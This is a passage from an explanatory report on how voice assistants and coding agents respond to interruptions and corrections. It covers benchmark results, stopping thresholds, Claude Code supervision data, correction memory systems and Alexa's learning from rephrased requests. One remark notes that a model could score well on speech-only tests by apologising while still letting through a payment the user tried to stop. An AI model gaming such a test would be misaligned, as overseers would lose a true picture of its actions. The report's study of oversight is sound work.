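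A language model then judges the reply in two ways. For task fulfilment, it compares the reply with one from GPT-4o Audio and decides which does more to achieve the next goal. For recovery quality, the reply passes only if it meets all of two to four requirements. GPT Realtime 2 did best on task fulfilment, winning 73% of its comparisons, but only 62% of its replies passed on recovery. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on recovery, at 70%, and won 59% of its comparisons. The table shows the share of replies that passed on recovery.

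| Interruption | Correct recovery | GPT Realtime 2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| A backchannel, such as "mm-hm" | Continue from the exact point of the cut | 19% | 68% |
| Impatience | Skip what the user does not want to hear | 52% | 58% |
| Correcting something the user said earlier | Accept the new information and carry on | 73% | 63% |
| Resisting a request or disputing a claim | Respond calmly and offer an alternative | 72% | 75% |
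| A new detail or quick question | Deal with it, then resume | 76% | 75% |
| A change of subject | Deal with it, then return to the task | 76% | 78% |

Backchannels should be the easiest case because the assistant only has to finish its sentence, but GPT models often started the sentence again, thanked the user for following along or said something new. The Gemini 2.5 models passed 62–68% of backchannel cases, while the later Gemini 3 and 3.1 models passed 13–32%.

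An assistant can also mishandle a correction it has understood. In one example, the assistant is about to email a summary to a customer, who says that the address has no hyphen. In the poor reply, the assistant accepts the new address but doesn't go on to send the summary. In the good reply, it accepts the address and goes ahead with the summary.

The corrections in IHBench all change something the user said earlier, as in "use my work email instead". There are only 25 of them, so the ten-point gap between the two models in the corrections row could easily be chance. The closest cases to an objection are the 105 in which the user resists or disputes what the assistant said.

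The Gemini models scored almost the same when they received transcripts instead of sound, so their mistakes came mainly from choosing the wrong response, not from mishearing the user. Nine open models scored higher with transcripts, by about eight percentage points on task fulfilment and six on recovery. The test was easier than real use because every model received the exact point of the interruption, which a live system can only estimate.

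*DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models in live conversation, including whether they stopped at all when interrupted. The test set has 4,691 short cases, 2,531 of them from recordings of real conversations between people. In the stopping and recovery tests, a simulator tracked what the model was saying and timed a prepared remark accordingly. The table shows results for six of the ten models that could take part. The last column, calculated from two separate scores in the paper, is the share of all interruptions after which the model both spoke again and took proper account of the interruption.

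| System | Stopped when interrupted | Typical delay | Kept talking when it should | Spoke again after an interruption | Spoke again and adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 100% | 2.4 s | 73% | 91% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 100% | 1.7 s | 70% | 97% | 76% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 100% | 1.6 s | 57% | 78% | 70% |
| Grok Voice | 100% | 2.4 s | 68% | 81% | 68% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 98% | 3.5 s | 86% | 44% | 30% |
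| Moshi | 98% | 1.0 s | 47% | 61% | 17% |

Every model nearly always stopped for a real interruption, but many also stopped for backchannels (such as "uh-huh"), background voices and remarks to other people. GPT-Realtime-2.1 stopped in 43% of the cases where it should have kept talking, which makes a perfect score on real interruptions less impressive.

Models were especially poor at adapting while they talked. A listener's "yeah, yeah" can mean that the explanation is too long, and a doubtful "hmm?" can mean that it is too difficult. On average, the models correctly kept talking in more than 85% of such cases, but when they did, they shortened the explanation only 4.5% of the time and simplified it only 5.7% of the time. These small signs of trouble are common in human conversation, and if an assistant ignores them, the listener may later interrupt more bluntly.

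One kind of interruption in DuplexAct corrects something in the model's current answer, which is closer to an objection than IHBench's corrections are. But these remarks come from conversations between people, who may correct a machine differently. Both tests score only speech, so a model could do well by stopping and apologising even if it still let through a payment the user was trying to stop.

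### How sure should an assistant be before it stops?

The best moment to stop depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the user really objects to the assistant carrying on. If a needless stop costs *F* and a missed stop costs *M*, the average costs are

cost of stopping = (1 − *p*) × *F*

cost of carrying on = *p* × *M*

Stopping is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *F* is less than *p* × *M*, which is the same as

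*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose the harm of a needless stop is 1. If an assistant is reading a weather report, talking over an objection is about as annoying as stopping for no reason, so *M* is also 1 and the threshold is 1/2. If the assistant is about to make a wrong payment, *M* might be 20, and the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 0.05. These values are only illustrations, and a developer would have to estimate them for each kind of action.

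The assumed detector in the earlier calculation found a real interruption 69% of the time and a complaint 41% of the time. The 69% figure applies to the weather report, because a user who interrupts with a question also wants the assistant to be quiet, and it is high enough to justify stopping. The 41% figure is the better guide for the payment, because someone who cuts in with "yes, go ahead" does not want the payment cancelled. That figure is still far above the threshold of 0.05.

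Even Alibaba's original trigger, which was wrong 89% of the time, would be accurate enough to justify holding a payment. If 60% of the real interruptions were complaints, the chance of a complaint when it fired would be 0.11 × 0.60, or 6.6%.

#### Pausing as a third choice

Pausing to find out what the user wants is often better than either stopping for good or carrying on. Suppose a pause always incurs a loss of 0.2 and always reveals what the user wants. Pausing then has a lower expected loss than carrying on when *p* is above 0.2/*M*, and a lower expected loss than stopping when *p* is below 0.8.

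| Chance of a real objection | Weather report | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Carry on | Carry on |
| 1–20% | Carry on | Hold and check |
| 20–80% | Pause and listen | Hold and check |
| Above 80% | Stop | Cancel |

The assistant can treat its speech and its actions differently. If it hears a faint "no" while making a payment, it can finish its sentence but hold the payment, because the user may not notice a two-second delay.

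A pause works less well if the assistant recovers badly. When GPT Realtime 2 stops for an "mm-hm", it usually fails to pick up where it left off, which makes a needless stop more disruptive. If *F* rises from 1 to 2, the threshold for the weather report rises from 0.50 to 0.67. An assistant that resumes smoothly can stop more readily.

A stop is also less useful if it comes too late. If stopping has only a 50% chance of preventing the wrong payment, the benefit of stopping halves and the threshold becomes 1/(1 + 10), or 0.09. The delays of 1.6 to 2.4 seconds for commercial systems in DuplexAct could easily be too long. One solution is for the assistant to allow time for an objection before it acts. Sample instructions from Salimi and colleagues require the assistant to read back critical details and get confirmation before any irreversible action.

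#### Why training needs more certainty

Suppose an assistant holds a payment on 20 occasions, each with a 5% chance that the user would object to the payment. On average, 19 of the holds are needless and one prevents a wrong payment. With the costs above, the needless holds cost slightly less than the wrong payment would have (19 against 20). If engineers then labelled all 20 users as dissatisfied and trained on the labels, 19 of the 20 labels would be wrong.

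An assistant may therefore be right to obey a "stop" even when confidence in it is far too low to use it for training. The assistant can also obey without knowing the reason for the "stop", but it needs the reason to learn from it.

### Interruptions as a way of supervising an agent

When an assistant works alone for minutes at a time, interrupting it becomes one of the main ways to supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied this kind of supervision in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which writes and runs software on a user's computer. The interruptions were not spoken, and users could follow the agent's work on a screen, whereas a smart speaker gives its owner little to watch.

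Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of its turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. Users with 750 sessions also let Claude act without any manual approval more often, in more than 40% of sessions compared with roughly 20% for new users.

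Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each step in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and Claude Code requires approval for each action unless users change the settings. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of steps uninterrupted. The figures do not show how many of those steps users checked.

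Claude itself classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for 500,000 turns that ended without one.

| Why users interrupted Claude | Share | Why Claude stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
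| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

The first two reasons in the left column account for 49% of interruptions, which gives a rough check on the earlier assumption that 60% of real interruptions are complaints. The true share of complaints in Claude Code could be higher, because the listed reasons cover only 68% of interruptions, or lower, because a user who supplies missing context may have no complaint. At least 19% of interruptions had nothing to do with a mistake, so a company that treated every interruption as negative feedback would mislabel many of them.

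On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it (16.4% of turns versus 7.1%), according to a summary by the software company Cosmic. A question from the agent has an advantage over an interruption because the user does not have to notice the problem first. But Anthropic did not measure whether Claude asked at the right moments, and some of its questions may have been unnecessary.

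In a separate analysis, the company examined nearly a million tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through other software. Claude classified only 0.8% of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This suggests that a low stopping threshold would be practical, because an assistant could be very cautious about these few actions without interrupting most of its work. However, nearly half of the sample came from software development, and the share of irreversible actions could be higher for assistants that lock doors and send messages.

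### Making a correction last

A user who says "no, the other Alex" today will not want to repeat the correction next week. An assistant can keep the correction without changing its language model, for example by saving it as a note, but it can still fail to follow the note.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *TellOnce*, using typed corrections from one person's coding sessions. They collected cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction, and used 19 of them as new tasks with 29 preferences to follow, such as deleting temporary files before finishing. Six models followed 31.6% of the preferences with no reminder and 42.5% with Mem0, a general memory system that looks up relevant notes. Putting all the rules in the model's input raised the figure to 55.0%. Choosing only the relevant rules did not help (54.0%), but checking the agent's work against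 those rules raised it to 70.1%.

TellOnce automates these checks. When a user corrects the agent, a language model decides whether the correction should apply in future and, if so, where. For example, "Keep the workaround in this project" becomes a rule for that project only. The system compares the new rule with existing ones, so a later correction can refine or replace an earlier one. It then prepares a test to detect violations of the rule and tries it on invented examples before using it. During later tasks, the system can block an action that breaks a rule or send the work back for revision. If it cannot build a reliable test, it keeps a clear rule as a reminder and leaves an ambiguous one inactive.

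The researchers let simulated users correct agents during one set of tasks, then tested the agents on new tasks without further corrections. The table shows how often the agents broke at least one of the user's preferences on ClawArena, a set of agent tasks. PGMem is another memory system.

| Model | No memory | Mem0 | PGMem | TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 73.6% | 34.7% |
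| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 93.0% | 81.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 88.1% | 68.8% |

On travel-planning tasks, TellOnce reduced the rate to 13–15%, compared with 16–37% for PGMem. The agents completed their tasks about as well as before. On ClawArena, giving GPT-5.6 Luna the relevant TellOnce rules as plain text cut its rate to 49.8%, and adding checks and revisions brought it down to 34.7%, so checking alone did not account for most of the improvement.

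Speech would add some difficulties. TellOnce bases each rule on the user's own words, which is a good safeguard in typed text but not when the speech recogniser mishears them. It removes a rule only when the user explicitly withdraws it, so a misheard correction could last until somebody notices. On a shared speaker, the assistant would also need to know which user means Taylor Swift when they say "Fearless". The researchers did not test long periods in which a user's preferences keep changing.

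#### Learning when to speak

In *Tap-to-Adapt* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026), people corrected a speech agent's timing by tapping a screen. A tap made the agent respond if it was silent and stop if it was active. Each tap also became a training example for a small model that decides when to speak, while the language model that writes the replies stayed the same.

The small model listens to the latest 15 seconds of sound and makes a new prediction every 0.2 seconds. If it puts the probability that the user wants a response above 0.5, the agent responds. After each example, the model trains again on several recent ones, with less weight on older examples. An example from step *i* has the following weight at step *t*:

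*w*<sub>i</sub> = *w*<sub>0</sub> × γ<sup>*t* − *i*</sup>

Here *w*<sub>0</sub> is the starting weight and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.9, an example from ten steps ago would count about a third as much as a new one, so the agent could adapt if a user's habits changed.

Twenty people aged 18 to 30 used the agent for 80 minutes each, with music in the background. Every six minutes they chatted with the experimenter for two minutes, and the agent had to learn not to join in. Half the participants started with an untrained model and half with one trained on the first group's taps. By the end, people in both groups tapped significantly less, whether to start the agent or to stop it.

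He and colleagues found that participants also adapted to the agent, adjusting their speaking speed and the length of their pauses. Nobody used an agent that did not learn, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from the users. Some participants tolerated the agent speaking too early and fell silent, which gives no correction to an agent that learns from taps. Fewer interruptions can even mean that an agent has become harder to stop, although in this study a tap always stopped the agent.

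A tap is also much easier to interpret than speech, because the system can record exactly when it happened and whether it meant "start" or "stop". Using the same method with spoken corrections would first require a reliable detector, because each falsely detected interruption would train the agent to stay silent when the user wanted an answer.

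## Learning from repeated and reworded requests in voice assistant logs

A correction saved for one user helps only that user, but if thousands of people reword the same failed request in the same way, a company can fix it for everybody, including those who gave up. Amazon's Alexa is the best-documented case of learning from such reactions at scale, and the evidence comes from spoken requests by millions of ordinary users. But Amazon's researchers wrote all the studies, often scored the results with Amazon's own models, and published mostly relative changes, so outsiders cannot tell how often Alexa failed. The studies also describe Alexa before Alexa+, the generative version that, according to Consumer Reports, Amazon has been rolling out since March 2025.

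### Turning sessions into paths

*Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in Alexa that replaces a request with a better one after speech recognition and before language understanding. For example, it changes "play babe shark" to "play baby shark", and the rest of Alexa handles the new text as if the user had said it. Alexa doesn't ask the user first, because asking for confirmation every time would annoy people.

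The system finds these rewrites in three months of anonymised logs:

1. It splits the logs into sessions, starting a new one when a user has been quiet for more than 45 seconds.
2. It deletes any "stop" or "cancel" that comes before the end of a session.
3. It reduces each request to its meaning, so that "play *Despicable Me*" and "put on *Despicable Me*" count as the same request.
4. It marks a session as a failure if it ends with "stop", or if the user leaves after Alexa has failed to handle the last request. Apart from a few special cases, everything else counts as a success.
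5. It joins all the sessions into one network and counts how often each request leads to each other request, to success or to failure.

The "Fearless" session would become "Fearless", "Fearless", "Fearless by Taylor Swift", success. Both stops disappear, so the new wording is the only evidence of a mistake.

The network is an absorbing Markov chain. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next step depends only on the current state, which here is the latest request. The chain is absorbing because every path ends in a state that it cannot leave, either success or failure. To decide whether to replace request *s* with request *t*, the system calculates

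score(*t*) = P(success | *t*) × [P<sub>1</sub>(*t* | *s*) + P<sub>2</sub>(*t* | *s*) + …]

Here P(success | *t*) is how often *t* leads straight to success, and P<sub>n</sub>(*t* | *s*) is the probability that a user who starts with *s* asks for *t* exactly *n* steps later. The system rewrites *s* if the best alternative scores higher than the chance that *s* succeeds immediately.

If *Q* is the table of probabilities of moving from any request to any other, one matrix contains the sums for every pair:

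*N* = *I* + *Q* + *Q*² + *Q*³ + … = (*I* − *Q*)<sup>−1</sup>

*I* is the identity matrix, which represents taking no steps. The logs contained about a million distinct meanings, which made the whole table too large to invert, so Amazon followed paths for at most five steps and solved a small table for each request.

#### "Play maj and dragons"

Suppose 100 users ask for the band Imagine Dragons and Alexa transcribes each request as "play maj and dragons". The request succeeds for 10 users and fails for 40. The other 50 ask again for "Imagine Dragons", which works 90% of the time. Rewriting the original request as "play Imagine Dragons" scores 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, compared with 0.10 for leaving it alone.

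Now suppose that 30 of the 40 failures were harmless stops, from people who got the right band and then answered the phone.

| | As logged | With 30 harmless stops relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded at once | 10 | 40 |
| Failed | 40 | 10 |
| Asked for "Imagine Dragons" | 50 | 50 |
| Score for leaving the request alone | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Score for rewriting | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The rewrite still scores slightly higher than the original request. With 36 harmless stops, the original would score 0.46 and the system should not rewrite it. Misreading silence has the opposite effect. If 30 users got the wrong band and said nothing, the log would show 40 successes when only ten users were satisfied, and the mistake would look much less serious than it was.

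The score may also understate the rewrite's benefit, because it counts only the 50 users who showed that they wanted Imagine Dragons, and the rewrite might help many of the 40 who failed.

Paths can have several steps. In an example from Ponnusamy and colleagues, Alexa transcribes the album title *Despicable Me* as "stickable me". A quarter of the time the user repeats the request and Alexa makes the same mistake, a quarter of the time the session fails, and half the time the user tries other wordings that lead to the right album. Each repeat gives the user another chance, so the score for the right album is 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/16 × 1/2 + … = 2/3.

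### How well the rewrites worked

| What Alexa heard | Rewrite | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Play shadow by Lady Gaga" | "Play Shallow by Lady Gaga" | Corrects a misheard title |
| "Don't ever play that song again" | "Thumbs down this song" | Uses a command Alexa knows |
| "Play Island ninety point five" | "Play Island ninety-eight point five" | Corrects the user's own mistake |
| "Play swaggy playlist" | "Shuffle my songs" | Loses what the user asked for |
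| "Play Carter Five by Lil Wayne" | "Play Carter Four by Lil Wayne" | Plays something else |

The system learned the last two rewrites by mistake. Users had tried several requests without success and settled for something else, and the system treated their second choice as what they had originally wanted. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* describes the same problem in music requests, where users who cannot get the song they want often ask for the same current hit instead. To catch such errors, Amazon compares how often users have problems with and without each rewrite, and blocks the rewrites that do significantly worse.

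Human annotators judged 93.4% of 5,679 rewrites to be accurate. A neural network trained on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrases scored 55.2% on the same requests. Ponnusamy and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that it was trained on each pair only once, so it could not learn which corrections many users had made.

In a live test of more than two weeks, rewriting reduced the defect rate by over 30%. Three months after the launch, Amazon found that 11.8 rewrites made users' experience significantly better for each one that made it significantly worse. The annotators' earlier estimate was close, at 12.0.

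These results are impressive, but the ratio counts each distinct rewrite once, so one bad rewrite of a very popular request could affect more users than a dozen good rewrites of rare ones. The ratio also leaves out rewrites without a significant effect in either direction. Amazon's own model, rather than users, judged which requests had gone wrong.

#### When a rewrite hides the original problem

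The rewrites changed the logs that the system learned from once Amazon started using them. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, give the example of "play theme", which Alexa often heard when users wanted Lorde's song "Team". The system learned to correct this, and users stopped complaining. In the new logs, "play theme" seemed to work well, so the system dropped the rewrite and the complaints came back. Without a fix, this cycle could repeat indefinitely.

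Recording every rewrite as an extra step in the path causes the opposite problem. If the system wrongly changes "play la da dee" to "play lady", users' complaints about the rewrite make the original request look defective.

The 2022 version gives each rewrite a weight. It compares sessions with and without the rewrite to estimate the probability that rewriting improves users' chance of success. It also reduces the weight of the path through the rewrite if users respond with similar wording, since they probably still have not got what they wanted. In a nearly six-week test across six languages, it had 22.7% (German) to 31.2% (French) fewer defects than the earlier version.

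The same problem could affect any assistant that learns from complaints. Once a fix works, the complaints that justified it disappear, so the company has to keep a record of what the assistant would have done without the fix.

### Borrowing the right answer from a rephrase

A table of rewrites only helps with the requests it contains. Park and colleagues used the same kinds of reaction to train a model that chooses among Alexa's possible interpretations of a request, so it could also learn to handle requests nobody had corrected.

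They used two other models to produce the training labels. The first filters out unreliable defects. It uses only the information Alexa had when the user spoke, such as the words and the type of device, to predict whether the user will be dissatisfied. Requests that repeatedly fail get high scores. If a user says "stop" because the phone rang, the score is low, because no model can predict the call from "play some jazz". This step reduced more than a million defects to just over 300,000.

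The second model reinterprets a failed request using the interpretation of a successful rephrase. In one case, a user asked, "What's the weather at Mission Beach today?", and Alexa replied that there were no missions near Long Beach. The user then asked about the weather in San Diego and got a forecast. The successful request was about the weather, so the first one probably was too. After training on over eight million pairs like this, the model could also suggest labels for failed requests that users never rephrased.

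Annotators checked both models on samples drawn equally from ten domains. Filtering raised the share of defects caused by language understanding, the only kind this method was meant to fix, from 14.3% to 39.0%. More than half of the remaining defects still had another cause or an unclear one. Of 1,000 new labels, 399 were better than Alexa's original interpretation, 77 were worse, and the rest were equal or impossible to judge.

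The final test compared the improved Alexa with the old one on 2,000 requests. The new interpretation was better in 367 cases, worse in 196 and about equal in 1,412, and the annotators could not decide on the other 25. That is fewer than two wins for each loss. This ratio is not directly comparable with 11.8, because it counts individual requests and includes differences too small to be significant for any one request. Generalising from corrections is also harder than reusing the most common ones.

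All 2,000 requests came from traffic where the two versions disagreed, which was less than 1% of the total. Park and colleagues kept the change small on purpose, but it still affected many people because there were tens of millions of requests a week. A live test on about 20 types of request gave a more favourable result, with the share of defects falling from 72.9% to 42.2% where the versions disagreed. However, the tool that counted these defects had also supplied the training labels, so the test would not reveal a mistake that the tool made consistently.

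Some of the losses came from applying the majority's habits to users who wanted something else. For example, a user wanted "Wings of Fire" in one format, but the system chose another, probably because more people ask for that one. Park and colleagues suggest that Alexa ask a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous.

### Testing alternatives on live requests

Later versions of Alexa's learning system relied on a feedback interpreter, a model that predicts whether each turn satisfied the user. According to Liu and colleagues, its input includes the turn, the two turns before it, the two after it, and the time between them. It can therefore use a "stop" in the middle of a session, which the Markov chain ignores. Its training included human judgements of satisfaction, so annotators still defined what counted as a defect.

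In a check on 20,000 turns, the interpreter estimated that Alexa's learning system had reduced defects by 19.8%, while human annotators put the figure at 17.1%. The interpreter slightly overestimated the reduction overall but underestimated it for music (12.5% against the annotators' 14.2%). Because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, they do not show how often the interpreter is right about a single turn.

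Alexa also had to choose between several possible rewrites, which might come from the Markov chain, the user's own history or a model that writes new requests. To test them, Amazon used a multi-armed bandit, a method named after the problem of a gambler who must find the best slot machine while playing. The options, or arms, included the original request, each rewrite, and asking the user.

For each arm, the system keeps a count α of satisfactory turns and a count β of defects, both starting at 1. When a request arrives, the system draws a random number for each arm from a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 that shows how plausible each success rate is given the two counts. It then uses the arm with the highest number and updates that arm's counts after the interpreter labels the turn satisfactory or defective.

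Suppose "Fearless by Taylor Swift" has eight satisfactory turns and two defects, and the original "Fearless" has one of each. The average draws are 9/12 = 0.75 and 2/4 = 0.50. Because the original has less data, its draws vary more, and it still has the higher draw about 18% of the time. This keeps the system testing it, which could matter if a new song called "Fearless" suddenly became a hit. However, some users get a worse result so that Amazon can learn from their reactions.

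Over six weeks, Alexa rewrote 5.2–5.3% of all requests, and these had about 18% fewer defects than comparable requests that were deliberately left unchanged. If the rewritten requests would otherwise have failed no more often than others, rewriting reduced Alexa's total defects by only about 1%. The true effect was probably larger, because the system targets requests that tend to fail.

### Finding the component that failed

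A rewrite works around a mistake without fixing the component that caused it. To fix that component, engineers first have to identify it, a task that Liu and colleagues call defect attribution.

In one example, a user says "Play 'It Will Rain'" too fast, and Alexa looks for a song called "Evil Rain". The user repeats the request, stressing "it will", and Alexa plays the right song. The two requests sound alike but have different transcripts, and the user is happy with the second result, so speech recognition is probably at fault. A model infers this from the sound, the transcript and the user's reaction, and the misheard recording becomes a training example.

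Liu and colleagues hoped to do the same for other components. "I'm not talking to you" would point to an error in the wake-word detector, and "I'm not Eric" to one in the speaker recogniser. They do not report how often their method identifies the right component, and the task is hard even for people. When Park and colleagues' annotators looked for the causes of ordinary defects, they attributed 29.8% to speech recognition, 14.3% to language understanding and 24.8% to a bad response to a correctly understood request, and could not explain the other 31.1%.

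Tulsiani and colleagues used repeated and reworded requests to improve speech recognition. They trained a "teacher" model that was also given what the user said before and after each request. On requests that users went on to repeat or reword, it made up to 9.6% fewer word errors than a model without this context. Speech from after the request helped more than speech from before it.

A live assistant has to respond before the user's next sentence, so the teacher transcribed about 25,000 hours of old requests to train a "student" that processes one request at a time. The student reduced errors by 3.1%, about a third of the teacher's gain. On home-automation requests, the teacher made 22.7% more errors than the baseline, perhaps because it relied too much on the rest of the conversation and too little on the words themselves.

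Attribution has probably become harder since then. In 2026, Daniel Rausch of Amazon told the Association for Advancing Automation that Alexa runs on more than 70 models, which Amazon trains and fine-tunes for different tasks.

### What pooling users' reactions can fix

Pooling logs from many users works well against accidents. One user stops a song because the doorbell rings, another coughs, and a third changes their mind, but these events rarely lead to the same wrong rewrite. Pooling also helps people who never found a wording that worked, since other users have found one.

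Errors that most users' sessions share do not average out. In the "maj and dragons" example, 30 silent users in every 100 raised the logged success rate from 10% to 40%. The typical sampling error around that 40% is five percentage points for 100 users and half a point for 10,000, so more data narrows the estimate around the wrong number. Counting a success only when the user listens for a long time would reduce the overcount but not remove it.

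Pooling also favours the majority, so a shared rewrite of "Fearless" would fail users who want the Pink Floyd song. Alexa partly solves this by searching for rewrites in each user's own history. Liu and colleagues give the example of "play imagine", which is a request for John Lennon's song from some users and Ariana Grande's from others. But one person's history contains few examples, so the system loses much of its protection against accidents. Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that the Markov chain performs poorly on rare and highly personal requests.

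Finally, a long record of success makes a system slow to stop using a rewrite that no longer works. If a rewrite has worked 900 times and failed 100 times, it has to fail another 800 times in a row before its success rate drops to 50%. Giving recent sessions more weight would help, and Ponnusamy and colleagues recommend this for future versions. In the meantime, they relied on separate checks that Amazon updated more often.

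### Recordings and consent

To learn from a rephrase, a company has to store what people say and know which requests came from the same device. Transcripts are enough for the Markov chain, but finding the cause of a misheard title or training a speech recogniser also requires the recordings.

Until 2019, Amazon kept Alexa recordings indefinitely, according to Popular Science's *Alexa is about to send everything you tell it to Amazon*. Three Echo models later offered a setting that processed requests on the device and sent no recordings to Amazon. Amazon removed the setting on 28 March 2025 as it introduced Alexa+, and told users that the generative features needed the cloud's processing power. KIRO 7 reported that fewer than 0.03% of Echo users had chosen the setting. The Washington Times (2025) said that Amazon would move these users to "don't save recordings", which sends recordings to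 the cloud but deletes them after processing.

Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* sets out the current choices. Users can delete their data themselves or choose one of these settings:

| Setting | Recordings | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Delete automatically | Deleted 3 or 18 months after the last request in a chat | Deleted at the same time |
| Don't save recordings | Deleted after processing | Deleted 30 days after the last interaction in a chat, unless the user deletes them sooner |

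Even with the second setting, Amazon keeps transcripts long enough to match a request with a rephrase made a few seconds later. It says it keeps them partly to improve its services. This setting also turns off voice ID, which recognises who is speaking, and that could make it harder for Alexa to learn individual preferences on a shared speaker.

Amazon says that it trains its models on users' interactions with Alexa and that people review an extremely small sample of them. In 2020, Amazon Science's *New Alexa features* named rephrased requests and interruptions as the cues for Alexa's automatic corrections. The current privacy page does not specify whether Alexa+ still learns from these cues. According to the page, joining Alexa+ turns on Follow-Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation, and on some devices interrupt Alexa, without repeating the wake word. Follow-Up Mode gives Amazon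 more chances to record spontaneous objections, but it probably also picks up more remarks meant for someone else in the room.

The rules are stricter for children. In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires verifiable parental consent before a company collects certain personal information from a child under 13, and Amazon's *Children's Privacy Disclosure* (2026) applies this rule to its services for children. The Independent reported that the Federal Trade Commission fined Amazon $25 million for keeping children's voice recordings in breach of US law. A learning system therefore needs a way to exclude children's speech when a parent has not agreed to its collection, even if a child's rephrased request would be useful for training.

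Deleting a recording does not undo what a model has learned from it. Amazon says that after deleting a user's data, it may keep using systems trained on that data and may keep copies no longer linked to the user's account. If Alexa learned a rewrite from a thousand people's rephrased requests, it could keep using that rewrite after all of them had deleted their histories.

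## Training language and speech models on user reactions

Alexa's learning system mostly reused wordings and interpretations that had worked for other requests. Training a language model on reactions changes the model itself, so a complaint about one answer can affect its answers to many other questions. Researchers have used a reaction as a numerical penalty, as a guide for rewriting the answer, and as extra information that changes the probability of each word in the answer. The main penalty study used real phone calls to build its detector but simulated callers to train its policy. The evidence for the other two methods comes from typed chat, which has no speech recognition errors or overlapping speech. Several studies have also trained speech models on interruptions, but mostly to teach them when to stop talking rather than what the user disliked.

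### A penalty for annoying the caller

*Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (Shi and Yu, 2018) used 914 recorded calls to a bus information service. Callers interrupted the system in 4,896 of 14,860 utterances, or 33%. To learn when callers were annoyed, annotators with access to the whole conversation labelled 517 turns from 50 calls. They marked 253 turns as negative, 254 as neutral and only 10 as positive.

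They then trained a classifier to predict these labels from the caller's voice, words and behaviour. The behaviour measures covered interruptions, repeated questions, restarts and use of phone buttons instead of speech.

| Evidence | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Behaviour (8 measures) | 0.596 |
| Voice (20 measures) | 0.635 |
| Words (164 measures) | 0.664 |
| Voice and words | 0.647 |
| All three | 0.686 |

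The most useful behaviour measure for the prediction was the total number of interruptions so far in the call, followed by whether the caller had interrupted in the current turn. This ranking doesn't show how often an interruption was a complaint. The total also grows over the course of a call, so it may partly measure the call's length. As on the Kyoto bus line, a caller who interrupts often may still be satisfied.

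Shi and Yu next used reinforcement learning to train a policy that asks for a departure point, a destination and a time, then gives the bus information. The basic reward was 20 for success, −10 for failure and −1 for each extra turn. Three other versions replaced the −1 with a sentiment score where they could:

reward = −5*P*<sub>neg</sub> − *P*<sub>neu</sub> + 10*P*<sub>pos</sub>

The three *P*s are the classifier's probabilities that the caller feels negative, neutral or positive. If it gives 75% to negative and 25% to neutral, the reward is −4, so one annoyed turn lowers the total reward as much as four ordinary ones.

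The experiment used simulated callers. To simulate their annoyance at each turn, the program looked for a real call in which the system had asked the same questions the same number of times, and copied that caller's behaviour. It found a match for only 36% of turns, and the versions differed in how they handled the rest.

| Reward | Success rate after training |
|---|---|
| Basic | 92.4% |
| Sentiment, with a random real caller when there is no match | 93.8% |
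| Sentiment, with −2.5 for a repeated question when there is no match | 94.1% |
| The same, with an extra −1 for every interruption | 94.3% |

All three sentiment rewards did significantly better than the basic one and shortened the calls. With the full set of penalties, the policy also learned faster, reaching 60% success after about 5,000 simulated calls, compared with 55% for the basic reward. But the separate interruption penalty raised the final success rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which was not significant. Shi and Yu suggest that the penalty was too small and too rare to matter, since interruptions occurred in 7.5% of the simulated turns. It also partly duplicated the sentiment score, which already took interruptions into account.

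The overall gain is real but hard to attribute to users' feelings. The simulator set a caller's mood by counting how often the system had asked each question, so the policy could earn a higher reward by repeating itself less. A designer could have written a rule against repetition without a sentiment detector. Raising the penalty for a repeated question from 2.5 to 5 made little difference, but raising it to 10 greatly reduced the success rate.

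In a separate test on the recorded calls, the researchers gave the predicted sentiment to the policy as an input, not as a reward. This slightly raised its F1 score for choosing what to say next, from 0.420 to 0.426. In one example, the system explained to an annoyed caller how to answer its question, while the version without sentiment just asked again. When used as an input, the reaction helps during the call itself, and the system does not need to know exactly which earlier action caused it.

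### A rewritten answer

Like the button presses in TAMER, a penalty records disapproval without the reason for it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* describes Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction, a method from Meta that keeps the reason.

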